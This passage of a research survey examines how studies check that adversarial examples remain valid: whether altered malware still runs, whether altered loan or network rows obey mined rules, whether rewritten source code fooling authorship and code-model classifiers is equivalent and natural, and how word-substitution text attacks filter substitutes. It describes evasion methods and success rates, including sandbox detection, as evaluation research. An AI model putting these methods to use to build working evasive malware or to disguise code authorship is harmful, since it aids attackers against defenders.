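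The rule prevents many false rejections, but it also makes false passes more likely. If the password thief's server is down during a third run of the original, S is missing from that run and so from the intersection, and the broken version passes. The union on the right side also makes the test more lenient. An altered program will pass if it sends the passwords in only one run out of five, or if it reads them in one run and connects in another but never does both in the same run.

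A stricter rule could compare how often each call occurs, but five runs are too few for that. If the original sends data in four of five runs and the altered program in one of five, chance alone would still produce a gap this wide about one time in five.

Digregorio and colleagues report that 89% of altered programs kept their behaviour. They call this a lower bound because some failures may be due to random variation. But the figure also includes any broken programs that passed the lenient rule, so the true share could be lower. Like the Android retest, the study has no control with unaltered programs. Applying the rule to two sets of five runs of each original would show how often it rejects an unaltered program.

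The paper also does not state how many programs the 89% covers. The 95% confidence interval would be about 81% to 94% for 100 programs and 87% to 91% for 1,000.

Digregorio and colleagues compare their 89% result with that of Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, whose altered programs all kept their function. In *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017), Rosenberg and colleagues left the program's own code largely unchanged and put a wrapper between it and Windows. The wrapper passes on the original calls and adds harmless ones, such as a request to read zero bytes from a file. This may well break fewer programs than Tarallo's changes to the code itself. However, Digregorio and colleagues note that the earlier study did not run each program several times. Even unaltered programs differ between runs, so a perfect score is hard to reach under a strict comparison. The two studies also used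 different malware, so the gap between 89% and 100% is weak evidence about which attack breaks fewer programs.

### Variation also affects whether the attack succeeds

A detector that classifies programs by their API calls receives a different sequence each time the program runs. Added calls that evaded detection in one run may end up in the wrong place in the next. Tarallo handles this in two ways. One runs the original program several times and plans the added calls for the longest sequence, while the other looks for additions that work on all the recorded sequences at once.

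The paper's headline success rate of up to 99% for altered programs comes from the first method under tight limits, where 72 of 73 runs fooled the detector. Under the loosest limits, the first method succeeded in 57% of 1,414 runs and the second in 65% of 1,571. These figures count runs rather than programs, and the paper does not report how many successful runs came from programs that passed the functionality test.

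*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), which presents an attack on Windows malware detectors called MalGuise, defines a measure that connects the two results. Its semantics preservation rate is the share of successful evasions that still behave like the original:

semantics preservation rate = (altered programs that evade and still work) / (altered programs that evade)

Multiplying the preservation rate by the attack success rate gives the share of detected programs that the attacker can turn into working, undetected malware. The preservation rate counts only programs that evade detection, so this calculation doesn't require the assumption, needed in the Android retest, that evasive programs work as often as the others.

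### When the program does nothing

Some malware looks for signs of a sandbox and stops if it finds any, to avoid being studied. If the original stops this way, an altered version whose harmful code no longer works may produce the same short record and pass the test. Repeating the test does not help, because the program may stop every time. A script that only compares the two records cannot detect the problem, but an analyst who knows from the code what the malware is supposed to do can tell that the harmful part never ran.

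Researchers usually leave such malware out. Rosenberg and colleagues removed programs that contained known sandbox checks and kept only sequences of more than 15 calls. Digregorio and colleagues excluded malware with fewer than 15 recorded calls from their evasion tests. Xu and colleagues needed PDFs that made network requests when opened in the Cuckoo sandbox. Code analysis had found such requests in 9,688 PDFs, but only 1,414 (15%) made any in the sandbox. The researchers attribute the difference to the imperfect network simulation and possibly to malware that detected the sandbox.

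These filters prevent two idle runs from counting as a match, but they also limit the results to malware that acts in a sandbox. Xu and colleagues argue that this limit is no obstacle for real attackers, who can build a test for the particular harm they intend. The results still do not measure what share of all malware would work after the changes.

Filtering a dataset can also hide the failures that a functionality test should count. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020) compared behaviour reports from VirusTotal and found that all 6,037 malware files in its dataset were functional after the attack appended bytes to them. But the study had excluded more than 90% of its original collection as non-functional, and the paper doesn't make clear whether those files failed to run before the attack changed them or only afterwards. If they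 failed only afterwards, every remaining file passed because the filter had removed the failures.

Malware can stay idle in a sandbox, so *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) tests harmless programs instead. It applies each type of change to them separately and compares their behaviour in Cuckoo before and after. It does not check the finished malware. This takes little work because one set of tests covers any number of attacks. However, changes that are safe on their own may conflict when an attacker combines them, and a change that does not affect ordinary programs may still affect malware.

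As in the Android tests, a time limit or a server that answers in only one of the two runs can cause the opposite error, a false rejection. A simulated network avoids some network differences between runs because it responds the same way each time. But if the malware waits for a particular reply from its real server, both versions may stop at that point, and the test then misses any damage to later code.

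### How realistic sandboxes are now

Sandbox operators have spent years removing signs that a machine is virtual. In *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes*, Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026) tested seven sandbox platforms and three real Windows 11 machines in February 2026, using 269 older checks for virtual machines and other signs of a sandbox. Between 1.9% and 7.6% of the checks were positive in the sandboxes, compared with 7.4% to 9.9% on the real machines. The real machines triggered slightly more checks than most of the sandboxes because modern Windows uses some virtualisation features by default.

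Installed software still distinguished the sandboxes from real machines. Sui and colleagues found twelve traces of AI tools and related software that appeared on the real machines but in none of the sandboxes. A newly installed Windows 11 machine resembled the sandboxes but became easier to distinguish from them as the researchers added such software. Planting imitation traces was not enough to disguise a sandbox, because simple consistency checks exposed most of them.

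The three real machines had identical hardware and a lot of AI software, and Sui and colleagues do not present them as typical. Malware that relied on these traces would also stay idle on any real computer without such software, so the attacker would lose victims. Sui and colleagues do not claim that any known malware uses this method.

A physical computer is probably only a partial solution for testers. A real PC, like the phone in the Android tests, would lack most signs of virtualisation, but it would still look unused if testers reset it to a fresh installation before each run. To make the malware act, they may have to install and maintain the software that a real victim would have, and restore exactly the same setup for the original and the altered program.

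## Tables and network traffic: constraints written as rules

A lender's model receives a loan application as one row of a table. Many intrusion detectors also receive a network connection as a row, with fields for packet counts, byte counts and durations. The fields in a row depend on each other, and people can often write these dependencies as rules. A program can then check an altered row using only arithmetic. The check doesn't need a sandbox, so it avoids problems such as malware that stays idle and behavior that differs between runs.

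### A loan application and its rules

In this invented example, an applicant wants to borrow $12,000, and the model rejects the application because it predicts a default.

| Field | Value | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $12,000 | Between $500 and $40,000 |
| Term | 36 months | Either 36 or 60 months |
| Yearly interest | 12% | The applicant cannot change it |
| Monthly instalment | $398.57 | Must follow from amount, term and interest |
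| Open credit accounts | 6 | Whole number, no higher than the total |
| Total credit accounts | 15 | Whole number |

Type rules limit what sort of value a field can hold, so nobody has 6.5 credit accounts. Range rules set a lowest and a highest value. Immutability rules protect fields outside the attacker's control, such as the interest rate, which the lender sets. Cross-field rules tie several fields together. The one for the instalment is

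instalment = amount × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where r is the monthly interest rate (here 0.01) and n the number of months.

Suppose an attack finds that the model accepts the application once the instalment drops to $310. That is an ordinary amount, but it violates the formula. For $310 to be correct, the applicant would have to borrow only about $9,333. A 60-month term would lower the instalment to $266.93, but the model may count the longer term against the applicant.

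In practice the lender would probably calculate the instalment itself. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes such a system, in which applicants control some fields, internal processing supplies the others, and a monitor can reject any row that breaks a rule.

Even an exact formula needs a tolerance for rounding, and a person has to choose it. The unrounded instalment is $398.5717…, so a check for exact equality would reject the genuine application. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) adds up the squared violations to measure how far altered loan records miss the rules. Its method fooled the model about as often as earlier attacks, and the altered records came much closer to satisfying the rules. But a record that comes close can still fail the check, so this sum cannot replace a count of the records that pass.

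### Rules written by people

*TabularBench* is a benchmark for attacks on neural networks that classify table rows. It has 360 rules for botnet traffic, 31 for patients in intensive care, 14 for phishing addresses, 9 for loans and 7 for Windows malware. Some rules follow from logic, such as that a web address must be at least as long as the hostname it contains, and that an address with "http" in it must also contain a slash. Others limit what the attacker can change, such as a rule that the attacker cannot reduce the number of connections.

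The paper does not report how long this took, but it describes the steps for the loan data. The team started with 151 fields from the loan company Lending Club, removed those that were often empty or that nobody would know at the time of the application, and marked 19 fields as under the company's control. Then they looked for relations between fields. Simonetto and colleagues searched widely for public datasets with real data, two classes and known relations, and found only five.

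Different people can also write different lists of rules. The main text of *TabularBench* gives nine rules for the loan data, its appendix gives ten, and *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* uses six with the same benchmark's loan data. Different versions of the dataset may explain some of this, but two studies that both report "valid" loan records may have checked them against different rules.

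The benchmark's attack, CAA, turns each rule into a penalty. The penalty is zero if a row obeys the rule, and might be 3 if, for example, the row has three more open accounts than total accounts. CAA combines a method that follows the model's gradient with a genetic search that favours rows that are changed only slightly, have a low penalty and are misclassified. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same attacks.

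A penalty discourages violations but does not prevent them, so *TabularBench* checks the finished rows and counts invalid ones as failed attacks. Even so, one network's accuracy on the loan data fell from 69.5% to 7.9%, and another's fell from 68.3% to zero. The malware detectors lost almost no accuracy. They may be robust, or the attack may have been unable to find valid rows because each rule involves most of the 24,222 fields.

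Simonetto and colleagues warn that attacks that ignore the rules make models look too robust. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, by Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, concludes instead that such attacks make models look too weak. The conclusions probably differ because counting invalid rows as failures makes these attacks seem to achieve little, while counting those rows as successes makes the attacks seem to achieve a lot.

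### Learning rules by elimination

Sheatsley and colleagues learned their rules from data with an algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984:

1. List the possible values of each field, after sorting continuous values into ranges.
2. Write down every candidate rule of the form "field 1 has one of these values, or field 2 has one of these values, or …".
3. Go through the genuine records and delete every candidate that a record breaks.
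4. Keep the candidates that are left.

Take a table with two fields. The protocol is TCP or UDP, two common ways of sending data over the internet. The service is SSH (remote login), DNS (looking up addresses) or NTP (setting clocks). There are 12 candidate rules, leaving out those that are always true or that allow no value for a field. Suppose the genuine records contain SSH over TCP, DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP and NTP over UDP. Two candidates survive:

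- The protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP.
- The protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS.

Together they forbid SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, as they should.

Now suppose the sample happens to contain no DNS requests over UDP. Two more candidates survive, and the rules then allow UDP only for NTP. The check will wrongly reject ordinary DNS requests, most of which use UDP.

The algorithm can also learn too little. Sheatsley and colleagues prove that with the full set of candidates, the surviving rules accept only the training records. They therefore allowed only one value per field in each rule, which constrains the attacker as little as possible. In the small example, this leaves six candidates, such as "the protocol is TCP, or the service is NTP". The four genuine records contradict all six, so the algorithm deletes them. With no rules left, SSH over UDP wrongly passes.

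The experiments used NSL-KDD, a collection of network connections from 1999, and features from 10,000 legitimate and phishing websites. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of fields, so the researchers kept only 11 of 41 fields for the network data and 10 of 48 for the websites. The algorithm found 5,330 rules for the network data and 1,995 for the websites. None of these rules can involve a field that the researchers dropped.

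To repair an invalid row, the software looks for the fields whose values satisfy the fewest rules. It lets up to 20% of the fields change and searches for new values that satisfy every rule. If there are none, the attack counts as failed. The software failed to repair about 40% of the website rows from PGD, a standard attack that changes many fields at once, but it repaired nearly all the rows from a new attack that changes one field at a time.

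The paper concludes from this procedure that rules make models more robust. With ten fields, the software could change only two during the repair. Some of the restored accuracy may therefore come from this limit, and a better attack might have found valid rows.

### Rules mined from pairs of records

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, built such an attack, using a type of rule that database researchers developed to find bad data. A denial constraint forbids a combination of conditions, often about two rows. For loans, it could forbid a larger loan from having a smaller instalment than another loan with the same term and interest rate:

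¬(term = term′ ∧ rate = rate′ ∧ amount > amount′ ∧ instalment < instalment′)

A genuine $10,000 loan over 36 months at 12% has an instalment of $332.14. The altered application for $12,000 with an instalment of $310 breaks the rule when compared with this loan. If the attacker had entered $350, the application would have passed, although the correct instalment is $398.57. Comparing it with an $11,000 loan, at $365.36 a month, would have exposed the error. So how much the rule catches depends on which genuine rows the software compares the application with.

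CaFA works in three stages:

1. **Mining.** A program called FastADC searches the training data for denial constraints with a violation rate of at most 1%. This tolerance keeps a single corrupt record from deleting a good rule, as it would in Valiant's algorithm. CaFA then ranks the rules, partly by how short they are and how well the data support them. It normally keeps 5,000, each with one genuine row for comparison.
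2. **Perturbing.** The attack changes fields in the direction that increases the model's error. It scales each step to the field's range, rounds whole numbers and switches categories as a unit. An optional addition repeats the attack while freezing the least useful field each time, so that fewer fields change in the end.
3. **Projecting.** If the row breaks a mined rule, a solver called Z3 looks for values that satisfy all of them. It may change up to half the fields, and CaFA searches for the smallest number that works.

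The solver does not use the model when it repairs a row, so the model may classify the repaired row correctly. The next table shows the results against a simple neural network before and after the third stage, for the version that changes few fields.

| Dataset | Fools the model | Obeys the rules | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 94.0% → 63.5% | 49.6% → 93.3% | 47.4% → 58.5% |
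| Bank customers | 78.1% → 44.7% | 16.2% → 66.4% | 16.0% → 27.3% |
| People's incomes | 87.5% → 65.2% | 20.8% → 61.7% | 20.4% → 32.4% |

For the bank data, a researcher who ignored the rules would report a success rate of 78%, though only 16% of the rows were also valid. The repair raised this share to 27%, but many rows no longer fooled the model afterward.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran their attack on the phishing data with Valiant's rules in place of denial constraints. The attack succeeded in 87.6% of cases, whereas Sheatsley and colleagues had reported 60%. This weakens the earlier claim that the rules themselves protect the model. But 87.6% is no better an estimate of the real danger than 60%, because Valiant's rules may allow many rows that could not exist.

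### When a row obeys the wrong list

A computer can check exactly whether a row obeys a given list of rules, but it cannot determine from the list alone whether the rules are right. A list is sound if every row that passes could really exist, and complete if every row that could exist passes. Either property is easy to get on its own, because an empty list accepts every row and so is complete, and a list that rejects every row is sound.

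Nobody has a table of all possible rows, so Ben-Tov and colleagues estimated completeness and soundness using data on 1,500 bank customers. For completeness, they counted how many of these genuine rows satisfied the mined rules. For soundness, they took four "golden" rules to be correct, broke one at a time by giving a field a random wrong value, and counted how often the mined rules rejected the result.

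| Mined rules | Number | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, short list | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, list used in the attacks | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, long list | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The 51,000 rules from Valiant's algorithm were hardly better than 100 denial constraints. The longest list caught every violation but rejected six out of seven genuine customers. The list used in the attacks was a compromise that rejected about one genuine customer in nine and missed a quarter of the violations. It may miss more during an attack, because attackers make small changes, which are harder to catch than random wrong values that are often far off.

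The attack's success rate also depended on the list of rules. On the bank data, it fell from about 78% with a list that scored poorly on a combined measure of soundness and completeness to about 30% with one that scored well. A published success rate for "valid" attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules were used.

The golden rules are themselves questionable. One requires students to be single and no older than 35, and another requires administrative workers to have a secondary education. At least 99.8% of rows comply with each, but a 40-year-old can study and an office worker can have a university degree. The soundness score therefore partly measures how well mined rules reproduce patterns in the sample that aren't real constraints.

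Sheatsley and colleagues tested completeness in a similar way. They learned rules from the training data alone and found that 1.7% of the network test records and 0.45% of the website test records broke them. They suggest that network operators could use a rise in violations as a sign that traffic has changed. But a violation may also come from an attack or a bad rule, so somebody has to find the cause.

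### Choosing and pruning the rules

Mining rules still requires human judgement. Sheatsley and colleagues had to decide how permissive the rules should be, and Ben-Tov and colleagues set the weights in their ranking after inspecting the results by hand. The larger task for people is to separate the accidental rules from the useful ones.

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2025), in *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking*, mine rules to control a generator of artificial network data. They do not study attacks, but they face the same difficulty. Their program, NetNomos, found nearly all the rules they had collected from earlier papers and internet standards, but thousands or even millions of other formulas may also fit the data. One of their examples is a rule that outgoing packets always outnumber retransmitted ones. An idle connection breaks this rule because both counts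 are zero.

Hè and colleagues argue that experts can often spot meaningless rules but cannot read through so many. They had a language model filter the rules instead, and report that it removed meaningless ones with over 98% precision and a false-positive rate below 0.73%. They made these meaningless rules themselves, by swapping the conclusions of good rules and keeping the results that still fitted the data. One such rule is that a packet from port 80 does not come from port 433, which is true and so would never reject a genuine packet. A plausible but false rule, such as "only NTP uses UDP", does more harm and may be harder to recognise.

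Handwritten rules need auditing as well. *TabularBench* takes the range of each loan field from the lowest and highest values in the training data, so an applicant who earns more than anyone in the sample breaks a rule. Its botnet rules limit packets to 1,500 bytes, the usual maximum on Ethernet networks, but some data centres allow larger packets.

### From a valid row to a real application or connection

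A row can obey every rule and still describe something the attacker cannot produce. Changing an applicant's income from $40,000 to $60,000 may break no rules, but the lender can ask for payslips. The applicant could honestly ask for $9,333 instead of $12,000, but would then receive less money, which may defeat the purpose of the attack.

Satisfying the rules also does not guarantee that a row would look normal to a loan officer. Simonetto and colleagues therefore limit the size of the change, measured with a standard mathematical distance. They note that nobody had compared the more specialised measures with human judgement.

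The surest way to test altered network traffic is to send it and see whether the attack still works. Sheatsley and colleagues point out that this may be impossible, because public datasets do not always include the original packets. They instead keep each field within the values seen for the same kind of attack. For instance, when an attacker floods a server, the packet rate has to stay within the range of known floods. This keeps individual fields realistic, but the combination may still describe a flood that does no damage.

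*Adversarial Network Traffic* (2020) notes that when a live connection starts, a chat or internet telephone program has no information about what its user will send. An attacker therefore cannot plan exact totals for the whole connection. In the paper's attacks, the attacker instead prepares a general change from earlier traffic and inserts it into new traffic, leaving the content of the packets intact.

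Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to turn altered rows into real objects by hand, using 11 phishing pages that had recently been online. They extracted each page's features, ran the attack, and used the altered row as a guide for editing the page. One row required a web address with one more character and one fewer digit, plus a function for sending email. The researchers put the function in code that never runs. The page still worked and looked the same, but the detector no longer flagged it.

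The best versions of the attack succeeded on six of the 11 pages (about 55%). With so few pages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 79%. The researchers could build no more pages when the attack enforced the mined rules than when it simply changed as few fields as possible. The rules included obvious relations, such as that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones between the proportions of different kinds of links, so some rows passed every mined rule and still described a page that nobody could build.

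## Rewritten source code: tests for behaviour, programmers for appearance

An altered table row may describe an object that nobody can build. An attacker who rewrites source code, the text that programmers write and read, avoids this problem by changing the program itself and then calculating its features. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) used this approach against classifiers that recognise a program's author by coding style, in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*. A programmer could use such an attack to stay anonymous or to frame somebody else for writing malware.

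The experiment used 1,632 C++ programs by 204 people who had all solved the same eight problems in a Google programming contest. Two classifiers correctly identified the author of 90% and 88% of the programs. The attack combines up to 36 kinds of rewriting, such as renaming variables or replacing one library function with another, and searches for a sequence that changes the classifier's answer. It made both classifiers identify the wrong author in 99% of attempts. When the attacker had two sample files from a particular programmer, the attack made the classifiers attribute the code to that programmer in 77% and 81% of attempts.

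Quiring and colleagues chose rewritings that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, then checked this by running the rewritten programs on test inputs. They also ruled out junk code and unusual syntax to keep the code plausible, then asked programmers to look for the rewritten files.

### When a rewritten loop changes the program

One of the rewritings turns a for loop into a while loop. Both of these loops print the numbers from 0 to 5:

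```
for (i = 0; i < 6; i++) { print(i); }

i = 0;
while (i < 6) { print(i); i++; }
```

Now suppose the original skips even numbers with the command `continue`, which jumps to the next pass. In the for loop, `i++` is in the header, so it still runs after a skipped number. In the while loop, `i++` is the last command in the body, so `continue` skips it too, and the program never finishes because `i` stays at 0.

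When a careful tool turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop, it would put a copy of `i++` before every `continue`, because skipping that step can make the loop endless. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe a simpler version that puts the step at the end of the body, but they also ran each program's tests after rewriting it, which would usually catch an endless loop.

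Other damage is easier to miss. Another of Quiring and colleagues' rewritings swaps a C++ string, which grows to fit its contents, for a fixed-size array. In their example the array holds 1,000 characters, including one that marks the end of the text, so an input longer than 999 characters may overwrite other data. They acknowledge that the two versions are not strictly equivalent.

Quiring and colleagues had a test file for each contest problem, and every rewritten program gave the same output as its original. Contest programs suit this check because they read input, print an answer and stop, so testers don't need a sandbox or repeated runs. However, the test file contains only the inputs the organisers chose. The researchers also note that some of the exchanged library functions behave differently in rare situations, such as when memory runs out.

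### Fifteen programmers look for the rewritten files

For the plausibility check, Quiring and colleagues recruited four undergraduates, six graduate students and five professional computer scientists. Each participant received nine solutions to the same contest problem, all by different authors. Three were unmodified references. Participants knew that three of the other six were modified, and had to label each of the six as original or modified and briefly justify their answers.

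The 15 participants labelled 60% of the files correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%. The undergraduates scored 66.7%, the graduate students 55.6% and the professionals 60%. If everyone marked exactly three files as modified, the published averages and standard deviations are consistent with two people finding all three modified files, eight finding two and five finding one. If all 15 had guessed, about seven would have found two and about seven one.

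Quiring and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell whether their attack has modified a file. The result is compatible with guessing, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 72%, so people may also have a moderate ability to spot the changes. With 15 people and this much variation between them, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference from guessing only if the true average is about 67% or more. Detecting a true average of 60% as reliably would take about 40 people. A small sample makes the attack more likely to appear successful, because failing to find a difference counts as success.

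The participants were more alert than ordinary readers, since they knew that half of the files were modified. But they had no other code by the same authors, which someone investigating a disputed program might well have. Contest code is also untidy to begin with, and several participants mistook the original authors' unused definitions or inconsistent operators for signs of the attack. The same rewritings might stand out more in a project with strict style rules.

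### What an equivalence proof covers

Researchers can replace some of the testing with an equivalence checker, which translates the original and rewritten programs into formulas. A solver like the one that repaired table rows in the previous section then searches for an input on which the programs' outputs differ. If it proves that no such input exists, the programs are equivalent for every input the formulas cover.

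For example, a program may calculate the midpoint between two positions in a list as (lo + hi) / 2 or as lo + (hi − lo) / 2, rounding down. With 32-bit whole numbers, a sum of 2³² or more wraps around and starts again from zero. The solver therefore looks for values with lo ≤ hi and

⌊((lo + hi) mod 2³²) / 2⌋ ≠ lo + ⌊(hi − lo) / 2⌋

Tests on short lists would never find a difference. The solver can find one at lo = hi = 2³¹, where the first version returns 0 and the second returns 2³¹. If the programmer adds the condition that both positions are below 2³¹, the solver can prove that the versions agree on all of the about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs of positions.

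No checker can do this for all programs, as the first section showed, and loops make it hard even for ordinary code. A solver can handle a loop by copying its body a fixed number of times, but a proof with ten copies covers only inputs that need at most ten passes. To cover any number of passes, the checker needs a relation between the two programs that holds after every pass. For the simple for and while loops above, it is enough that all variables have the same values in both programs. The relation is harder to find if one program uses a loop and the other uses a function that calls itself.

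The checker also needs a description of every library function. Without one, it can assume that the function always returns the same result for the same arguments. This is enough if both programs call the function in the same way, but not if the attack has replaced one output function with another. When Quiring and colleagues imitated particular programmers, replacements of library functions made up 30% of the changes in attacks on one classifier and 20% in attacks on the other. If the programs read files or wait for a server, the checker needs a description of that behaviour too.

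Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, note that existing checkers focus on specific areas, such as database queries. Their collection of program pairs includes formal proofs only for assembly code, in programs of 8 to 29 lines. The collection's C++ contest programs, which have no such proofs, average 74 lines. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) uses Haskell because its functions have no hidden state or side effects, which makes them easier to reason about.

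For Quiring and colleagues' attack, it might be more practical to prove only that the changed lines are equivalent to the original ones, because most of the rewritten programs that hid their author differed from the original by fewer than five lines. The proof would still have to cover any other code those lines affect.

### Language models as equivalence checkers

Language models can read both programs and predict whether they are equivalent without any of these formal descriptions. Li and colleagues tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs, half of them equivalent. The best model overall, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right 78% of the time. The table shows the best result by any model for each kind of pair. Guessing would give 50%.

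| Difference between the two programs | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Renamed variables (Python) | 91.5% |
| Rewritten short assembly programs | 84.5% |
| Different solutions to a contest problem (Python) | 84.2% |
| Different solutions with renamed variables (Python) | 83.2% |
| Removed code that may or may not matter (C) | 68.8% |
| Reorganised programs for graphics processors | 62.3% |

When the two versions looked very different, the models tended to call them inequivalent. On the graphics programs, o3-mini recognised 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones, so using it to check an attack would wrongly reject most valid programs of this kind. Li and colleagues also took an equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly and removed a command that makes parallel tasks wait for each other. The model still wrongly called the programs equivalent, and it did so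 again when they removed a different one.

A newer benchmark gives much better results. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) applied up to five changes to short Python programs, such as turning for loops into while loops. The best of the five models they tested judged 99.7% of 4,500 pairs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 88% when the researchers did not tell it to reason step by step. The weakest model reached 55% and called almost every pair inequivalent.

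But the harmful changes in this benchmark are fairly crude, such as swapping plus and minus or reversing a comparison. Saghatchian and colleagues also discarded any supposedly harmless change that made a program fail its tests or exceed the time limit. The benchmark would therefore exclude a while loop that never ends because of `continue`, although a checker of attacks has to catch this kind of error. If the tests missed the damage, the pair would stay in the benchmark labelled "equivalent", and a model that correctly labelled it "not equivalent" would be marked wrong.

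Programs that people wrote separately seem to be harder for models to compare. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun (2026) found that models do not reliably judge whether two human-written programs do the same thing, either within one language or across two. Sun examined 81 failures by hand and attributed them mainly to missing knowledge and faulty reasoning, such as premature conclusions.

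Current models may do better on the hard pairs, because Li and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, and the five in *SCRBench* are not the strongest of 2026. Even so, a correct verdict from a model is not a proof. A model could help by picking out suspicious rewritings for further testing, especially if it gives an input on which the two programs supposedly differ, because running both on that input would check the claim.

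### Asking developers whether code looks natural

Attacks on other models of code have often relied on renaming. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) acknowledges that every change to code is perceptible, but argues that renaming some variables does not affect readability and so goes unnoticed. Later studies asked programmers to judge the altered code. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), four programmers gave an attack that ignored naturalness an average of 1.86 out of 5, but found the study's own attack, ALERT, natural. In *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023), four other programmers compared 450 pairs of code snippets without knowing which attack had produced them. ALERT and the study's new attack both scored about 4.5, while an older attack scored 2.94.

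Le-Cong and colleagues studied a wider range of changes. They first interviewed four senior developers, three of whom were unsure what "natural" meant for a change to code. They used the interviews to define a change as unnatural if it makes the code less readable or breaks its conventions. Ten other developers then applied this definition to 1,098 rewritings of Java programs, with five judging each one.

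At least four of the five raters judged 641 rewritings (58%) natural and 214 (19%) unnatural. The raters were split on the rest. Agreement beyond chance was only fair, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The developers most disliked changes to whole statements, such as exchanging loops or splitting conditions, and judged more than 60% of them unnatural. They also rejected some of the names that ALERT's method suggested, such as `V` in place of the variable `v`. Java programmers normally begin variable names with a lowercase letter.

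*NatGVD* (2025) reported a more favourable result for similar changes. Ten participants with computing backgrounds saw a list of rewriting rules with short examples and agreed that all the rules looked natural. Four said they would not split conditions or turn while loops into for loops this way themselves, but had seen others do it. Because the participants judged the rules rather than the programs that the attack produced, they could not notice where a rule worked badly.

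In Le-Cong and colleagues' study, raters saw each change next to the original code and judged whether it made the code worse. In Quiring and colleagues' study, participants saw each file without its original and judged whether an attack had modified it. A rewrite can make code worse without looking like an attack, because people write plenty of code that is hard to read. Only the test without the original matches the definition of plausibility in the first section.

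### Scores that replace the developers

An automatic naturalness score measures how well a language model can predict the code. If a program consists of n tokens (words and symbols) t₁ to tₙ, its cross-entropy is

H = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Code that the model finds predictable gets a low score and supposedly looks natural.

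Le-Cong and colleagues compared this score with their developers' verdicts. Given one unnatural and one natural rewriting, the score should rank the unnatural one higher. Depending on the language model, it did so only 40% to 49% of the time, worse than chance. The score of a rewritten program depended almost entirely on that of its original, with a correlation of at least 0.96. Suppose a rewriting raises one program's score from 2.0 to 2.2 and another raises a different program's from 3.0 to 3.03. The second program still has the higher score, although the first program's score rose more.

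They therefore divided the increase by the original score, which gives 10% and 1% in this example. This relative score ranked the pairs correctly 55% to 70% of the time, again depending on the model. It did not clearly separate the rewritings that the developers had disagreed on. Like the tests of behaviour, it requires the original program.

Some tests of such scores are easier to pass. *Dependency-Aware Code Naturalness* (2024) created unnatural code by inserting blocks that never run and giving variables names like `VAR_1`. A score that recognises this code as unnatural may still miss a rewriting that only an experienced developer would find odd.

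### What expertise adds

People who cannot program would have little chance of noticing such oddities, because they would not know that programmers usually count with a for loop or that `V` is a strange name for a Java variable. The user studies above included only people who can program, so they do not measure how much expertise helps. In Quiring and colleagues' study, the five professionals did no better than the four undergraduates, but these groups are too small to compare. Professional programming may also be poor practice for spotting forgeries.

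These studies need programmers as raters, but few have the time and they cost more than lay raters, so the samples are small. The five studies had 4, 4, 10, 10 and 15 participants. Le-Cong and colleagues still collected about 5,500 judgements, because each of their ten developers rated hundreds of rewritings. That is enough to compare how these ten judged different kinds of rewriting. It is weaker evidence of how other developers would judge them, since others may well disagree, as these ten often did with each other.

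## Altered text: similarity scores against readers

Deciding whether an altered film review still means the same thing takes judgement, because a review can't be tested by running it, as rewritten code can. An attack may try hundreds of wordings, and having a person read each one would take too long. Researchers have therefore used software instead, usually to calculate how similar the altered text is to the original. When they later showed such texts to readers, the readers' judgements often differed from the software's results.

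### How word-replacement attacks check themselves

Most of the attacks in these reader studies replace individual words. TextFooler (Jin et al., 2019) is typical. It removes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the classifier's score. It then tries substitutes, starting with the most important word, until the classifier changes its answer. These attacks use a few automated checks to reject bad substitutes.

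One check is to take substitutes only from a list of synonyms. The attack in *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) can use WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. The attack leaves out broader terms because they lead to odd replacements, such as "rank" for "fifth". Even synonyms may not fit, because many words have several meanings. WordNet offers "exploitation" for the noun "use" and "practice" for the verb, so the attack keeps only synonyms from the most frequent part of speech.

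Other attacks use word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. Software compares two vectors u and v by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. TextFooler accepts a substitute word only if its similarity to the original word is at least 0.5. It also uses a sentence encoder, which produces one vector for a whole sentence, and requires the altered sentence's vector to stay close to the original's.

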